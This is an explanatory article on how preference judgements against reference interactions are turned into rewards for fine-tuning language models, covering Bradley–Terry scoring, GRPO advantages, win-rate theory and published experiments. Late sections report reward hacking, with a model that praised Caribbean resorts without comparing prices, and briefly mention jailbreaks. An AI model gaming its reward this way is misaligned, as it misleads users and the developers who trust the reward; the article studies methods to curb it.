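# Reference interactions as baselines for preference judgements in fine-tuning

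## How a preference against a reference interaction is made

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a large body of writing, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of data so that its answers suit the people who will use it. Much of this fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a number called a reward, and an update makes well-rewarded answers more probable. Researchers call the model a policy in this setting because it assigns a probability to every possible answer.

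For arithmetic or computer code, a short program can often check the answer and supply the reward. No such program exists for a short story or a chemistry lesson, so developers rely on preferences. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads two attempts at the same task and picks the better one. One attempt is the candidate interaction, which the model in training has just produced, and the other is a reference interaction, which serves as the baseline. Both begin with the same starting input, which is the prompt or opening situation, and each may be a single response or a whole conversation that includes the user's later turns. Training requires a number, so the verdict is converted into one, called the preference signal.

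### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

The best-known way of training on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to chat with a model that offered two possible replies at each turn and, for the helpfulness data, to choose the more helpful one. The researchers used tens of thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second language model that scores a single response to an input and learns to score the chosen reply above the rejected one. The assistant then wrote replies to many prompts, and each reply's score became its reward. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual recipe, which adds supervised fine-tuning (imitation of sample answers) before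 these steps.

Reward models of this kind usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about where preferences come from. Each interaction has one hidden score r, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these chances, so, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the fit ranks responses to one prompt without determining whether any of them is good.

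In this classic arrangement, people make their comparisons before reinforcement learning begins. During reinforcement learning, the reward model gives each response a pointwise score, which rates it without a reference interaction. Training against references moves the comparison into the learning loop. One argument for this comes from *UniCreative* (2026), a paper on training models to write fiction and other creative text, which objects that a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without something fixed to measure it against. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found a more concrete problem when they trained a language model to reason about a single response and then label its quality, using the probability of the favourable label as the reward. About 42% of these probabilities fell below 0.1 and 46% above 0.9, which made it hard to tell apart two responses of similar quality.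 They report that when a judge compares two responses and reasons in writing first, its probability for "A is better" also tends to collapse towards 0 or 1, and they prefer to count wins instead.

### One training step, followed through a lesson

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) built a simulated classroom in which one language model plays a teacher and another plays a student with its own habits, such as a liking for class discussion. The teacher is the model being trained, and the judge compares complete lessons. The invented example below follows the same setup, except that it uses three reference lessons where Lang and colleagues used one.

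The starting input is a student's question about why the periodic table has rows and columns. The student learns best by asking questions but does not say so. The candidate is the lesson that the model in training then gives. The model asks what the student has already noticed about the table, explains that elements in the same column behave alike, and answers two questions along the way.

The trainer also has three other lessons that began with the same question:

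- *The lecture*, from a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. The teacher recites facts and refuses a request for discussion, and the student gives up.
- *The quiz lesson*, from another company's model. The explanation is correct, a quiz follows, and the student passes it without having asked anything.
- *The prediction lesson*, written by a human teacher. The student guesses the properties of an element from its neighbours, gets one wrong, and works out why.

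A judge then compares the two interactions. In most current work, the judge is a language model with written instructions. Lang and colleagues' prompt describes a good lesson (clear, enthusiastic, open to questions) and asks which of two interactions is better. A large model, Gemini Ultra, labelled pairs of lessons using this prompt, and a smaller model trained on those labels gave the verdicts during training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a prompt that begins by stating that both models received the same instruction. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses one that allows a tie and instructs the judge to ignore length, order and the assistants' names.

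Warning the judge about order may not be enough. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed pairs of texts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both orders, and Claude gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore assign positions at random. In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) always put the candidate second. They reason that the disadvantage pushes the model to improve, and that judging each pair only once halves the number of judgements.

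Suppose the judge prefers the candidate to the lecture and to the quiz lesson, but prefers the prediction lesson to the candidate. The simplest preference signal is the share of wins, here 2/3. Researchers have used several other conversions:

- Lei and colleagues compare with one reference at a time and pay 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.
- Jia and colleagues pay +1 for a win and −1 for anything else.
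- Lang and colleagues use the probability that their preference model gives to the candidate's winning.
- Wang and colleagues count wins over several references and multiply by 0.1.

With a single reference and a yes-or-no verdict, an interaction slightly better than the reference gets the same reward as one that is much better. More references give a finer scale, provided that they differ in quality.

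### From reward to update

A reward of 2/3 means little until the trainer knows what the model usually gets on this question. A popular way of finding out is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *OR Else* (2026) traces to an earlier paper called DeepSeekMath. The trainer samples a group of candidates from the same starting input, rewards each of them, and computes for each an advantage:

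advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage makes the candidate's words more probable in future and a negative one makes them less probable, with limits on how far a single update can go. Say the model in training gives four lessons on the periodic table, of which the candidate above is lesson A:

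| Lesson | Against the lecture | Against the quiz lesson | Against the prediction lesson | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | win | win | loss | 2/3 | +1.41 |
| B | win | loss | loss | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | win | loss | loss | 1/3 | 0 |
| D | loss | loss | loss | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean is 1/3 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so the update pushes the model towards lesson A and away from lesson D. The prediction lesson was the best of all the lessons, but it contributed nothing to the update because it beat all four candidates. Without it, the rewards would be 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the advantages would be exactly the same. A comparison is informative when its verdict differs between the candidates that the trainer wants to tell apart, and here only the comparisons with the lecture and the quiz lesson were informative.

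If the prediction lesson had been the only reference, all four rewards would have been 0. When every sample in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that input, a general weakness of GRPO that *RePO* (2025) describes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the rewards there hardly vary.

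GRPO thus adds a baseline, the group mean, to any references the judge sees. Not every method needs it. Jia and colleagues use their +1 or −1 directly as the advantage, and Lei and colleagues train mainly with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, in which a separate network estimates the expected reward. Whatever the update rule, the trainer repeats the step over many starting inputs. Wang and colleagues used 7,500, usually with eight candidates for each.

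### Where the references come from

The reference lessons in the example came from a person, another model and the frozen starting model. The remaining source is the model being trained.

Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant, and used these as references in their evaluation. Crowdworkers preferred the trained model's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time. This figure is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against stated references, and can only be interpreted relative to them. Bai and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of performance on real-world tasks.

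Having another model write the reference is cheaper than having a person write it. Wang and colleagues used AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of 805 user prompts, where a judge compared their model's answers with those of a GPT-4 version from late 2023. They took the win rate as their main score. Lei and colleagues use other models' texts during training. For every writing task, they collected texts from Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 and sorted them by quality. They first compare the candidate with the weakest text. When the candidate wins, the next comparison on that task uses a slightly stronger text.

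Lei and colleagues add a text by the frozen starting model to each list because the other four models generally write better than the model being trained, which has 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Without a reference of similar quality, it would win too rarely at first to learn much. In one version of their method, Wang and colleagues draw all their references from a fixed policy and call them anchors. They generated the anchors in advance, in about an hour on 16 graphics processors. Since the anchors never change, a response that beats five of them at the start of training would still beat five at the end, if the judge is consistent.

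Current-policy references come from the model as it stands during training, so they need no outside writer and improve as the model does. Jia and colleagues pick one response at random from each group and compare the whole group with it. Lang and colleagues sample two conversations from the current model and compare them. The other version of Wang and colleagues' method compares every response in the group with every other and bases each response's reward on its number of wins. The drawback of current-policy references is that the same lesson may earn a high reward early in training and a low one later, because the references have improved.

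Wang and colleagues' formula shows that using anchors reduces the number of comparisons only when there are fewer than half as many anchors as other responses in the group, although the paper presents anchors as the more efficient choice. Its main experiments use eight responses and eight anchors, which make 64 pairs, while comparing the eight responses with one another would make 28.

### The other "reference" in these papers

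Papers on fine-tuning also use the word "reference" for something that no judge ever reads. Reinforcement learning can push a model into odd text that happens to score well, and developers restrain it with a penalty for straying from where it began. The measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the probabilities of one model move away from those of another. Bai and colleagues subtract it from the reward:

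total reward = reward-model score − 0.001 × KL divergence from the initial policy

They add that the penalty may have been unnecessary with such a small factor. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, explains that standard GRPO puts the penalty in the training objective instead of the reward. In both cases, the fixed model in the penalty is called the "reference policy" or "reference model", and it is typically the frozen starting model.

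The model in the penalty need not write a lesson, because the penalty uses only the probability that this model assigns to the candidate's words. A reference interaction is a text that a judge reads. The frozen starting model can write the reference interactions as well as serve in the penalty, or it can serve in the penalty alone. Lang and colleagues separate the two roles in their main algorithm, where the opponent is the current model and the penalty refers to a fixed policy, written μ. In a variant, they draw the comparison conversations from a blend of the current model and μ, so the two roles overlap. In Wang and colleagues' paper, "reference policy" means the source of the anchors. Jia and colleagues call their method "reference-free" because it needs no fixed outside text, although each comparison uses a reference drawn from the group.

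### What the shared starting input holds constant

All seven lessons in the example, four by the model in training and three references, answer the same opening request from the student, so they share a topic and a level of difficulty. If the judge compared a lesson on the periodic table with one on adding fractions, its verdict would reflect both the teacher's skill and the ease of the subject, and a model could earn rewards by drawing easy questions. When both sides start from the same input, an easy question helps them equally.

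The student's later turns can differ from those in the reference interaction. In Lang and colleagues' classroom, the student is a language model whose replies depend partly on what the teacher has just said and partly on chance. A student who loses patience halfway may be reacting to poor teaching or may have done so by chance, and a single verdict on the whole lesson does not show which. Comparisons of single responses avoid this problem because no user turn follows the response.

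Judges who are asked the same question can also have different tastes. Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, and on about 320 test comparisons the workers and the researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A judge who likes brisk exposition might well prefer the quiz lesson to lesson A, and lesson A's reward would then drop from 2/3 to 1/3.

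The quality of the references is also unspecified. Replacing the prediction lesson with a second dull lecture that lesson A also beats would raise lesson A's reward from 2/3 to 1 without any change to lesson A.

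## Theory: what a comparison can and cannot identify

A win rate reflects the quality of both the candidate and whatever it was compared with. How far a trainer can separate the two depends on assumptions about the judge. The Bradley–Terry model is a useful starting point because it gives exact answers, although real judges depart from it.

### What cancels

Write the hidden score of an interaction y from the starting input x as a sum of two parts:

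r(x, y) = c(x) + q(x, y)

Here c(x) is an amount that every interaction from x receives, such as a bonus for an easy question, and q(x, y) is what the interaction itself adds. For a candidate A and a reference B from the same input, the difference that enters the Bradley–Terry formula is

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = c(x) + q(x, A) − c(x) − q(x, B) = q(x, A) − q(x, B)

The amount c(x) cancels whatever its size, and it can differ from one input to the next. More data of the same kind can't recover it. A million verdicts on periodic-table lessons and a million on fractions lessons would determine the differences within each subject but not the gap between the subjects, because no verdict compares a lesson on one with a lesson on the other.

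The cancellation removes the input's difficulty, but also any record of whether both interactions were good or both were bad. If two lessons score 5 and 4, the first has a 73% chance of winning, the same as if they scored −5 and −6. A judge shown two useless lessons still picks one, and training receives the same number as if both had been excellent.

For choosing among responses to one input, the loss costs nothing. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, write the best policy attainable in RLHF with a KL penalty as one that gives each response a probability proportional to

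(probability under the fixed policy) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding c(x) to every score multiplies every term by the same factor, which drops out once the probabilities sum to 1. GRPO discards c(x) even when the rewards are pointwise scores, because subtracting the group mean removes anything that all the candidates share. The missing constant matters for questions that cross inputs or concern an absolute standard, such as whether the model teaches chemistry better than fractions, or whether its best lesson is good enough for a school. Same-input comparisons cannot answer these, and some other measurement, such as an absolute label, has to.

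### How the reference sets the size of the signal

The reference's own quality does not cancel. Take two candidates scored 1 and 2 and let each face references of different quality:

| Reference's score | Win chance of the candidate scored 1 | Win chance of the candidate scored 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.150 |
| 1.5 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.245 |
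| 3 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.150 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.011 |

The better candidate has a higher win chance in every row, but the difference is about 22 times as large with the reference at 1.5 as with the reference at −3. This is because the logistic curve has slope p(1 − p) at a win chance of p, which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A trainer who sees only wins and losses must estimate the win chances by counting. Each candidate needs about 31 comparisons with the reference at 1.5, or about 760 with the reference at −3, for the difference to reach twice its standard error, a rough threshold for telling it from luck.

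The same flattening is a problem when fitting scores to verdicts. Changing an estimated win chance from 0.51 to 0.50 moves the implied score difference by 0.04, while a change from 0.99 to 0.98 moves it by 0.70. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive an error bound for fitted score differences that has p(1 − p) in the denominator, so the bound grows without limit as verdicts become one-sided. They advise choosing pairs whose rewards are relatively close.

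With win-or-lose verdicts the signal can vanish altogether, since GRPO learns nothing from a group whose members all receive the same reward. If eight independent candidates face one reference and each wins with probability p, the chance that all eight verdicts agree is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

The share of groups without a signal is 0.8% when each candidate wins half the time, 17% at a win chance of 0.8, 43% at 0.9 and 66% at 0.95. A reference that is too strong leaves as many groups without a signal as one that is too weak. The formula treats the candidates as equally good, but differences in quality give few additional groups a signal. With four candidates scored 1 and four scored 2, a reference at 1.5 leaves 0.6% of groups without a signal, and a reference at −3 leaves 91%. In practice, the same judge also compares all the candidates with the same reference text, so the verdicts are probably not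 independent, and shared quirks would make unanimous groups more common.

When the reference is weak, the groups that do yield an update are erratic. Typically seven candidates win and one loses, which gives the loser an advantage of −2.65 and each winner +0.38. In the group with four better and four weaker candidates and the reference at −3, a lone loser is one of the better candidates 27% of the time, and the update then pushes hard against it. A fixed reference becomes weak relative to the model as the model improves, which is an argument for drawing references from the current policy.

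A judge that returns a probability, like the preference model of Lang and colleagues, avoids unanimous groups. The values 0.982 and 0.993 differ, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales that difference up to the usual size. It also scales up the judge's errors, and an error of 0.01 in either probability would be about as large as the difference itself.

### What GRPO's normalisation optimises

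Vojnovic and Yun analysed how this division changes the objective, leaving aside GRPO's limit on the size of an update. In a group of two, the candidate with the higher reward always gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however far apart the rewards are, so even detailed ratings contribute only their order. Apart from constants, training then maximises the chance that a response from the new policy earns a higher reward than one from the old policy. This is a win rate against a recent version of the model, even if every reward began as a pointwise score.

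In very large groups, the objective approaches the gain in expected reward over the old policy, divided by the standard deviation of the old policy's rewards. The sizes of reward differences then matter, and they matter more on inputs where the rewards vary little. With one reference and win-or-lose verdicts, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of winning. As the reference becomes too easy, the raw difference between two similar candidates shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p), while the normalised difference shrinks only in proportion to √(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.95, the raw difference is 19% of its maximum and the normalised difference is 44% of its maximum. Normalisation therefore offsets part of the saturation, but it cannot help in a small group where every verdict is the same.

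### When the reference changes the order

Under Bradley–Terry, the choice of reference cannot change which of two candidates has the higher win rate. The logistic function is increasing, so if A scores higher than B, A is more likely than B to beat any given reference, and therefore any mixture of references. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) extends this from single responses to whole models. A model that maximises the win rate against one set of references also maximises it against any other.

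This holds for the unpenalised optimum. With a KL penalty, Zhang and Ranganath's formula for the best attainable policy weights each response by exp(win rate / β). For the candidates scored 1 and 2 and β = 0.1, training against the reference at 1.5 multiplies the odds of writing the better response by about 11.6, while training against the reference at −3 multiplies them by only 1.12, which leaves the model close to where it started. Rewarding the log-odds of winning instead of the probability removes this dependence on the reference, because the log-odds are r(A) minus the reference's score, and that score is the same for every candidate. Under Bradley–Terry, RLHF with a reward model optimises this quantity.

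Without Bradley–Terry, the reference can reverse the order. Let two candidates have these chances of winning:

| | Against R1 | Against R2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 70% |

If R1 supplies a share w of the comparisons, A's win rate is 0.4 + 0.4w and B's is 0.7 − 0.1w, so they are equal at w = 0.6. B leads 65% to 60% with an even mix, but adding a second copy of R1 puts A ahead 67% to 63%. No pair of hidden scores can produce this table, because the first column requires A's score to be higher and the second requires B's to be higher.

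A careful judge could produce such numbers. Suppose A is a lively lesson with some loose statements and B is an exact, dry one. R1 is also exact and dry, so liveliness stands out when the judge compares A with it. R2 is lively and full of mistakes, so accuracy stands out when the judge compares a lesson with it. The reversal can occur even if the judge's preferences are transitive. If the judge also prefers B to A directly, every majority verdict fits the single ranking B, R2, A, R1, so checking the judge for cycles would not reveal the problem. A trainer who draws more than 60% of the references from R1 will still reward A above B.

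Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, give an example with self-driving cars. Policy A aims at comfort and policy B at speed, and 60% of people prefer A. A policy that mixes the two beats both because it does acceptably on each criterion, but nobody could have predicted this from the overall comparison of A and B. The researchers therefore propose asking for a separate comparison on each criterion. They also note that ranking by average win rate fails a test from voting theory called independence of clones, so near-copies of one option can change the winner, as the second copy of R1 did above. Using five references from closely related models may similarly amount to counting one reference five times.

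### Is win rate the right objective?

If win rates depend on the references, one might look for a better objective. Zhang and Ranganath argue that preference data alone cannot support one. They define an evaluation as a rule that takes a model, a set of inputs, a judge and a source of references, and returns a number. They impose two conditions on it:

- With one input, one response and one reference, the number must rise with the chance that the judge prefers the response.
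- When inputs, responses or references come in a mixture, the number must be the matching weighted average.

The second condition reduces every case to single comparisons, and the first determines what each comparison contributes. The only evaluations that satisfy both are averages of h(p), where p is the chance that the candidate beats the reference and h is any increasing function. Setting h(p) = p gives the ordinary win rate.

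Several familiar measures fail these conditions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method that trains the model on stored pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Zhang and Ranganath show that its loss can improve while the win rate falls, for instance when the model ranks the stored pairs better but starts writing bad responses that no stored pair covers. Imitating only the preferred response in each pair has a different limit. If both responses come from the starting model, perfect imitation reaches a win rate over that model of

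0.5 + 2 × (variance of the responses' average win chances)

with the variance averaged over inputs. If half the responses have a win chance of 0.4 and half 0.6, the result is 0.52. A model whose responses are all equally good gains nothing, for the same reason that a unanimous group gives GRPO nothing to learn from.

The argument holds under its premises, but they are narrow. It shows what an evaluation can extract from comparisons, but it gives no reason to collect only comparisons. The trainer also still has to choose the references and h, and these choices can change the result when Bradley–Terry fails. In the example with R1 and R2, A scores higher on win rate when R1's share exceeds 60%, and on average log-odds when it exceeds about 56%. Between those shares, the two evaluations rank the candidates differently, although both satisfy the conditions.

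Zhang and Ranganath's experiments also suggest that the choice of objective was not the main obstacle. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, to beat the responses of its starting version, and varied h, the penalty and the source of the preference probabilities. On one dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the final win rates ranged from 34% to 70%, and no choice of h was consistently best. Training with the same judge that did the final scoring did not reliably help. The training loss, which measures how well the optimisation worked, predicted the win rate better than any of the design choices. They sampled only one reference per input at each step, so noisy rewards may have contributed to these results. The results do not contradict the theorem, but they make it risky to infer from theory which method will train the better model.

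### What a reward model learns when Bradley–Terry fails

Bradley–Terry is a strong assumption. Zhang and Ranganath calculate that if a judge prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, then under Bradley–Terry the judge must prefer A to C about 78% of the time. Developers fit the model anyway. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the fit finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence averaged over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

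The fitted scores therefore depend on which comparisons someone chose to collect. Suppose the data compare A and B only with R1 and R2, in the same proportions for both. At the best fit, each candidate's predicted share of wins equals its observed share, so the fitted scores rank A and B by win rate, and the ranking reverses at the same 60% mark. A reward model trained on these data scores each candidate without showing a reference, but the order of the scores still depends on the mix of R1 and R2 in the data.

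Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition under which Bradley–Terry holds exactly. It is enough that, for each input, the winning and losing responses come independently from two fixed sources. A developer can arrange this by always taking winners from a good generator and losers from a bad one. The fitted score is then

r(x, y) = log(probability that the good source writes y / probability that the bad source writes y)

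If the good source produces a response ten times as often as the bad source, the response scores 2.3. This satisfies the statistical assumption, but the score measures how closely a response resembles the output of one generator. A harmless verbal habit of the good source would raise the score just as readily as a correct explanation.

### Raters who differ, and how much they care

So far the judge has been a single source of probabilities. When many people supply the verdicts, an 80% win rate could mean that everyone prefers A and sometimes errs, or that 80% of people prefer A and 20% prefer B. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects a verdict but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, a passing mood, or the instruction to judge by harmlessness instead of helpfulness.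 They prove that if every pair of alternatives is equally likely to be compared, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the alternatives by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each alternative by its average chance of beating the others.

A candidate's win rate against a set of references is a Borda count with the references as the other alternatives, so it has the same faults as that rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learning methods that combine many people's preferences, points out that Borda can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head. Suppose 45% of raters rank three lessons A, B, C, 10% rank them A, C, B, and 45% rank them B, C, A. Lesson A beats each of the others with 55% of the vote. But lesson B beats C with 90%, so B averages 67.5% against A's 55% and wins the count. B wins only because the comparison includes C, which no rater ranks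 first.

Comparisons also don't show how strong a preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' choices. Most users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, while the low-income minority badly needs to know about it. In an example with invented numbers, 80% of users have high incomes. Each high-income user values omitting the grant at 1 and mentioning it at 0, while each low-income user values omitting it at 0 and mentioning it at 10. Mentioning the grant has the higher average value, 2.0 against 0.8, but loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

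A cardinal rating, which records how much an answer is worth to someone, would preserve the difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting reported utilities by least squares recovers the average utility even when the raters' identities are hidden. This result assumes that one person's 10 means the same as another's, which is rarely guaranteed for ratings on a numerical scale. They also show that comparisons can be manipulated, because raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to steer the learned model. They propose keeping the comparisons but having the reward model estimate a spread of possible scores for each response. When they trained such a model on mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, a wide spread identified the responses on which the two aims conflicted. Lowering the scores of these responses made the model much less likely to prefer answers to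 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

Comparisons can reveal the strength of a preference if raters make more mistakes when the options are close. The Bradley–Terry model assumes this, so a 73% win rate corresponds to a gap of one point. A perfectly consistent rater gives the same verdict whether the gap is small or large, so the verdicts don't reveal its size. Judge models whose probabilities collapse towards 0 or 1, like the one Wang and colleagues used, lose this information in much the same way.

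*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much average utility can be lost because of the missing information. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility a policy could give people and the average utility the trained policy gives them. The lowest distortion any method can guarantee is roughly β/2, where β now measures how consistently people choose the option they value more. If someone picks a worthless option over an ideal one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the guaranteed distortion is about 2.34, so people get at least 43% of the achievable average. The guarantee gets worse as people become more consistent, because their mistakes reveal how strong their preferences are.

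Nash learning from human feedback attains this guarantee by searching for a policy that no rival would beat more than half the time, after allowing for a KL penalty. It finds the opponent as part of the solution, so the trainer doesn't have to choose a reference. The paper's results for ordinary RLHF are more negative, though it leaves open the common case in which the compared responses come from the policy used in the KL penalty. These are worst-case bounds, and either method could do far better for a population whose members have similar tastes.

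### The cost of a shared starting input

Everything above assumes that the candidate and the reference share an input. Sun and colleagues question this assumption. Bradley–Terry doesn't require it, and neither does their alternative, which trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response will win. They also prove that comparing responses to different prompts can yield more accurate labels.

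The proof first assumes that the scores of responses to each prompt follow a bell curve with its own centre and width. The scores of two responses to the same prompt differ only by their scatter around a shared centre, while those of responses to different prompts also differ by the distance between the centres, so their expected gap is at least as large. The theorem covers any family of single-peaked, symmetric distributions that differ only in centre and width. It also assumes that a rater's accuracy depends only on the size of the gap and rises with it at a diminishing rate. Under these assumptions, raters label pairs from different prompts correctly at least as often as pairs from the same prompt.

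In Sun and colleagues' simulation, the rater labels 67.5% of pairs correctly when the scores for one prompt have a variance of 1, and 77.8% when the variance is 4. If each prompt's scores have a variance of 1 and the prompts' mean scores follow a bell curve with a variance of 3, a random cross-prompt pair behaves like a pair drawn at a variance of 4. Compared with same-prompt pairs, the expected gap between scores doubles and accuracy rises by about ten percentage points.

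Part of the gain, however, comes from differences in c(x), which same-input comparisons remove. A correct label saying that an answer to an easy question beats an answer to a hard one may teach the reward model mostly about the questions. A pair with a large gap is also easy to label correctly, but the label provides little information, which is why Sun and colleagues' error bound favours close pairs.

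They tested the idea with six base models and two datasets, using existing reward models as simulated raters. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs were better at picking the best of 500 responses. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and it shrank when they paired the best of ten responses with the worst. This supports choosing responses that differ in quality, which a trainer can also do when comparing responses to a single prompt. The simulation cannot test the assumption about raters, because they built it in.

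*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2025) measured how often human raters agreed with each other. On summaries of Reddit posts, agreement was 69% when both summaries were of the same post and 62% when they were of different posts. On responses to requests for help, it was 70.1% when the request was the same and 68.8% when the requests were different. Agreement isn't accuracy, but it should have risen if larger gaps made these judgements easier. Comparing responses to different prompts seems to be harder in a way that the theorem leaves out.

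The same study also found preferences that same-input labels don't capture. Bansal and colleagues took pairs of responses to different prompts that had both won, or had both lost, their original comparisons. Human and machine raters expressed a preference in 71% of cases. When one response had won its original comparison and the other had lost, raters preferred the one that had lost 19% of the time, so some rejected responses answered their own prompts better than some chosen responses answered theirs. Training on both same-prompt and cross-prompt comparisons raised the win rate over DPO by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 on requests for help, although ChatGPT both supplied the training preferences and judged the results. Bansal and colleagues caution that some pairings make little sense, such as a reply about cooking fried rice beside a reply about stealing a neighbour's wifi.

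These results concern the data for training a reward model or for methods like DPO. Borrowing a reference from another input is less useful in a reinforcement-learning loop, where a group of candidates from one input is compared with a reference. Under Bradley–Terry, the difference between the two inputs' constants multiplies every candidate's odds of beating the reference by the same factor, so the candidates stay in the same order, but the signal may shrink. For example, a reference scored 1.5 among its own input's responses, taken from an input whose constant is 4.5 points lower, would act like the reference at −3 and leave most groups of eight with no learning signal.

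## Training experiments on single responses

The effect of the references is easier to isolate with single responses than with whole conversations. Researchers have varied how the references enter the reward, how many there are and which model writes them.

### Subtracting the references' scores

The smallest change to ordinary RLHF keeps the pointwise reward model and subtracts the score that it gives to the references. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sampled up to five responses to each prompt from the frozen starting model before training began. They rewarded each candidate with

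r(candidate) − mean of r(references)

The subtracted amount is the same for every response to a given prompt, so GRPO would cancel it. Shen and colleagues instead trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), where a baseline can reduce noise in the updates.

On about 100 harmlessness prompts, evaluators preferred the resulting model to one trained with ordinary PPO in 32% of comparisons, preferred the PPO model in 15%, and called the rest ties. GPT-4 decided the clear cases, and three people voted on the others. The reward rose most on prompts where the starting model had scored poorly.

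Shen and colleagues also varied the number of references. On helpfulness prompts, the lead over PPO grew from about 3 percentage points with one reference to about 18 with five. For summaries with one reference, they report a gain of 3 points but list 42% wins and 45% losses, which is a deficit of 3 points. Measured with a separate reward model, the win rate on summaries was 74%, 81% and 80% with one, three and five references, so increasing from one to three seems to help, but increasing to five may not help further.

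### Turning the difference into a predicted win rate

Subtraction leaves the reward without a ceiling. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) pass each difference through the sigmoid function σ, the S-shaped curve in the Bradley–Terry formula, and average over M references:

reward = (1/M) × [σ(r(candidate) − r(reference 1)) + … + σ(r(candidate) − r(reference M))]

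Each term is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the candidate beats that reference. The references come from the frozen starting model, so the reward is a predicted win rate against it. Fu and colleagues call the method Preference As Reward, or PAR. The reward model scores each response separately and the formula compares the scores, so no judge reads two responses together.

PAR is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of answering better. When asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, a model trained on the raw score praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length but never compared the prices. Early in training, the candidates resemble the references, so the differences between their scores are near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest and the model learns fastest. Later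 the curve flattens, and a very high score adds hardly more reward than a high one. The same saturation makes comparisons with weak references uninformative, but here it limits how much a model can gain from reward hacking.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, separately with each of several rewards, making one pass over about 33,000 examples each time. They then used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each trained model's responses to AlpacaEval prompts with the starting model's. The win rates below are adjusted for response length.

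| Reward | Uses references | Win rate over the starting model | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | no | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Raw score, clipped to a band around its running mean | no | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 | no | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Log of the chance of beating a strong reference | yes | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| PAR | yes | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The failed methods also produced much longer text than the starting model, whose responses averaged 899 in length. The rescaled score did almost as well as PAR without using any reference, which suggests that the fixed ceiling accounted for most of the improvement. Clipping provides no fixed ceiling, because its band rises with the mean.

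The references helped more when training ran longer. In a second pass over the data, the win rate of the rescaled score fell while PAR's held steady. Applying the sigmoid to the raw score, without subtracting a reference, also did much worse than PAR. One reference worked as well as ten, perhaps because the reference mainly serves to put the early candidates on the steep part of the sigmoid, and one score is enough for that.

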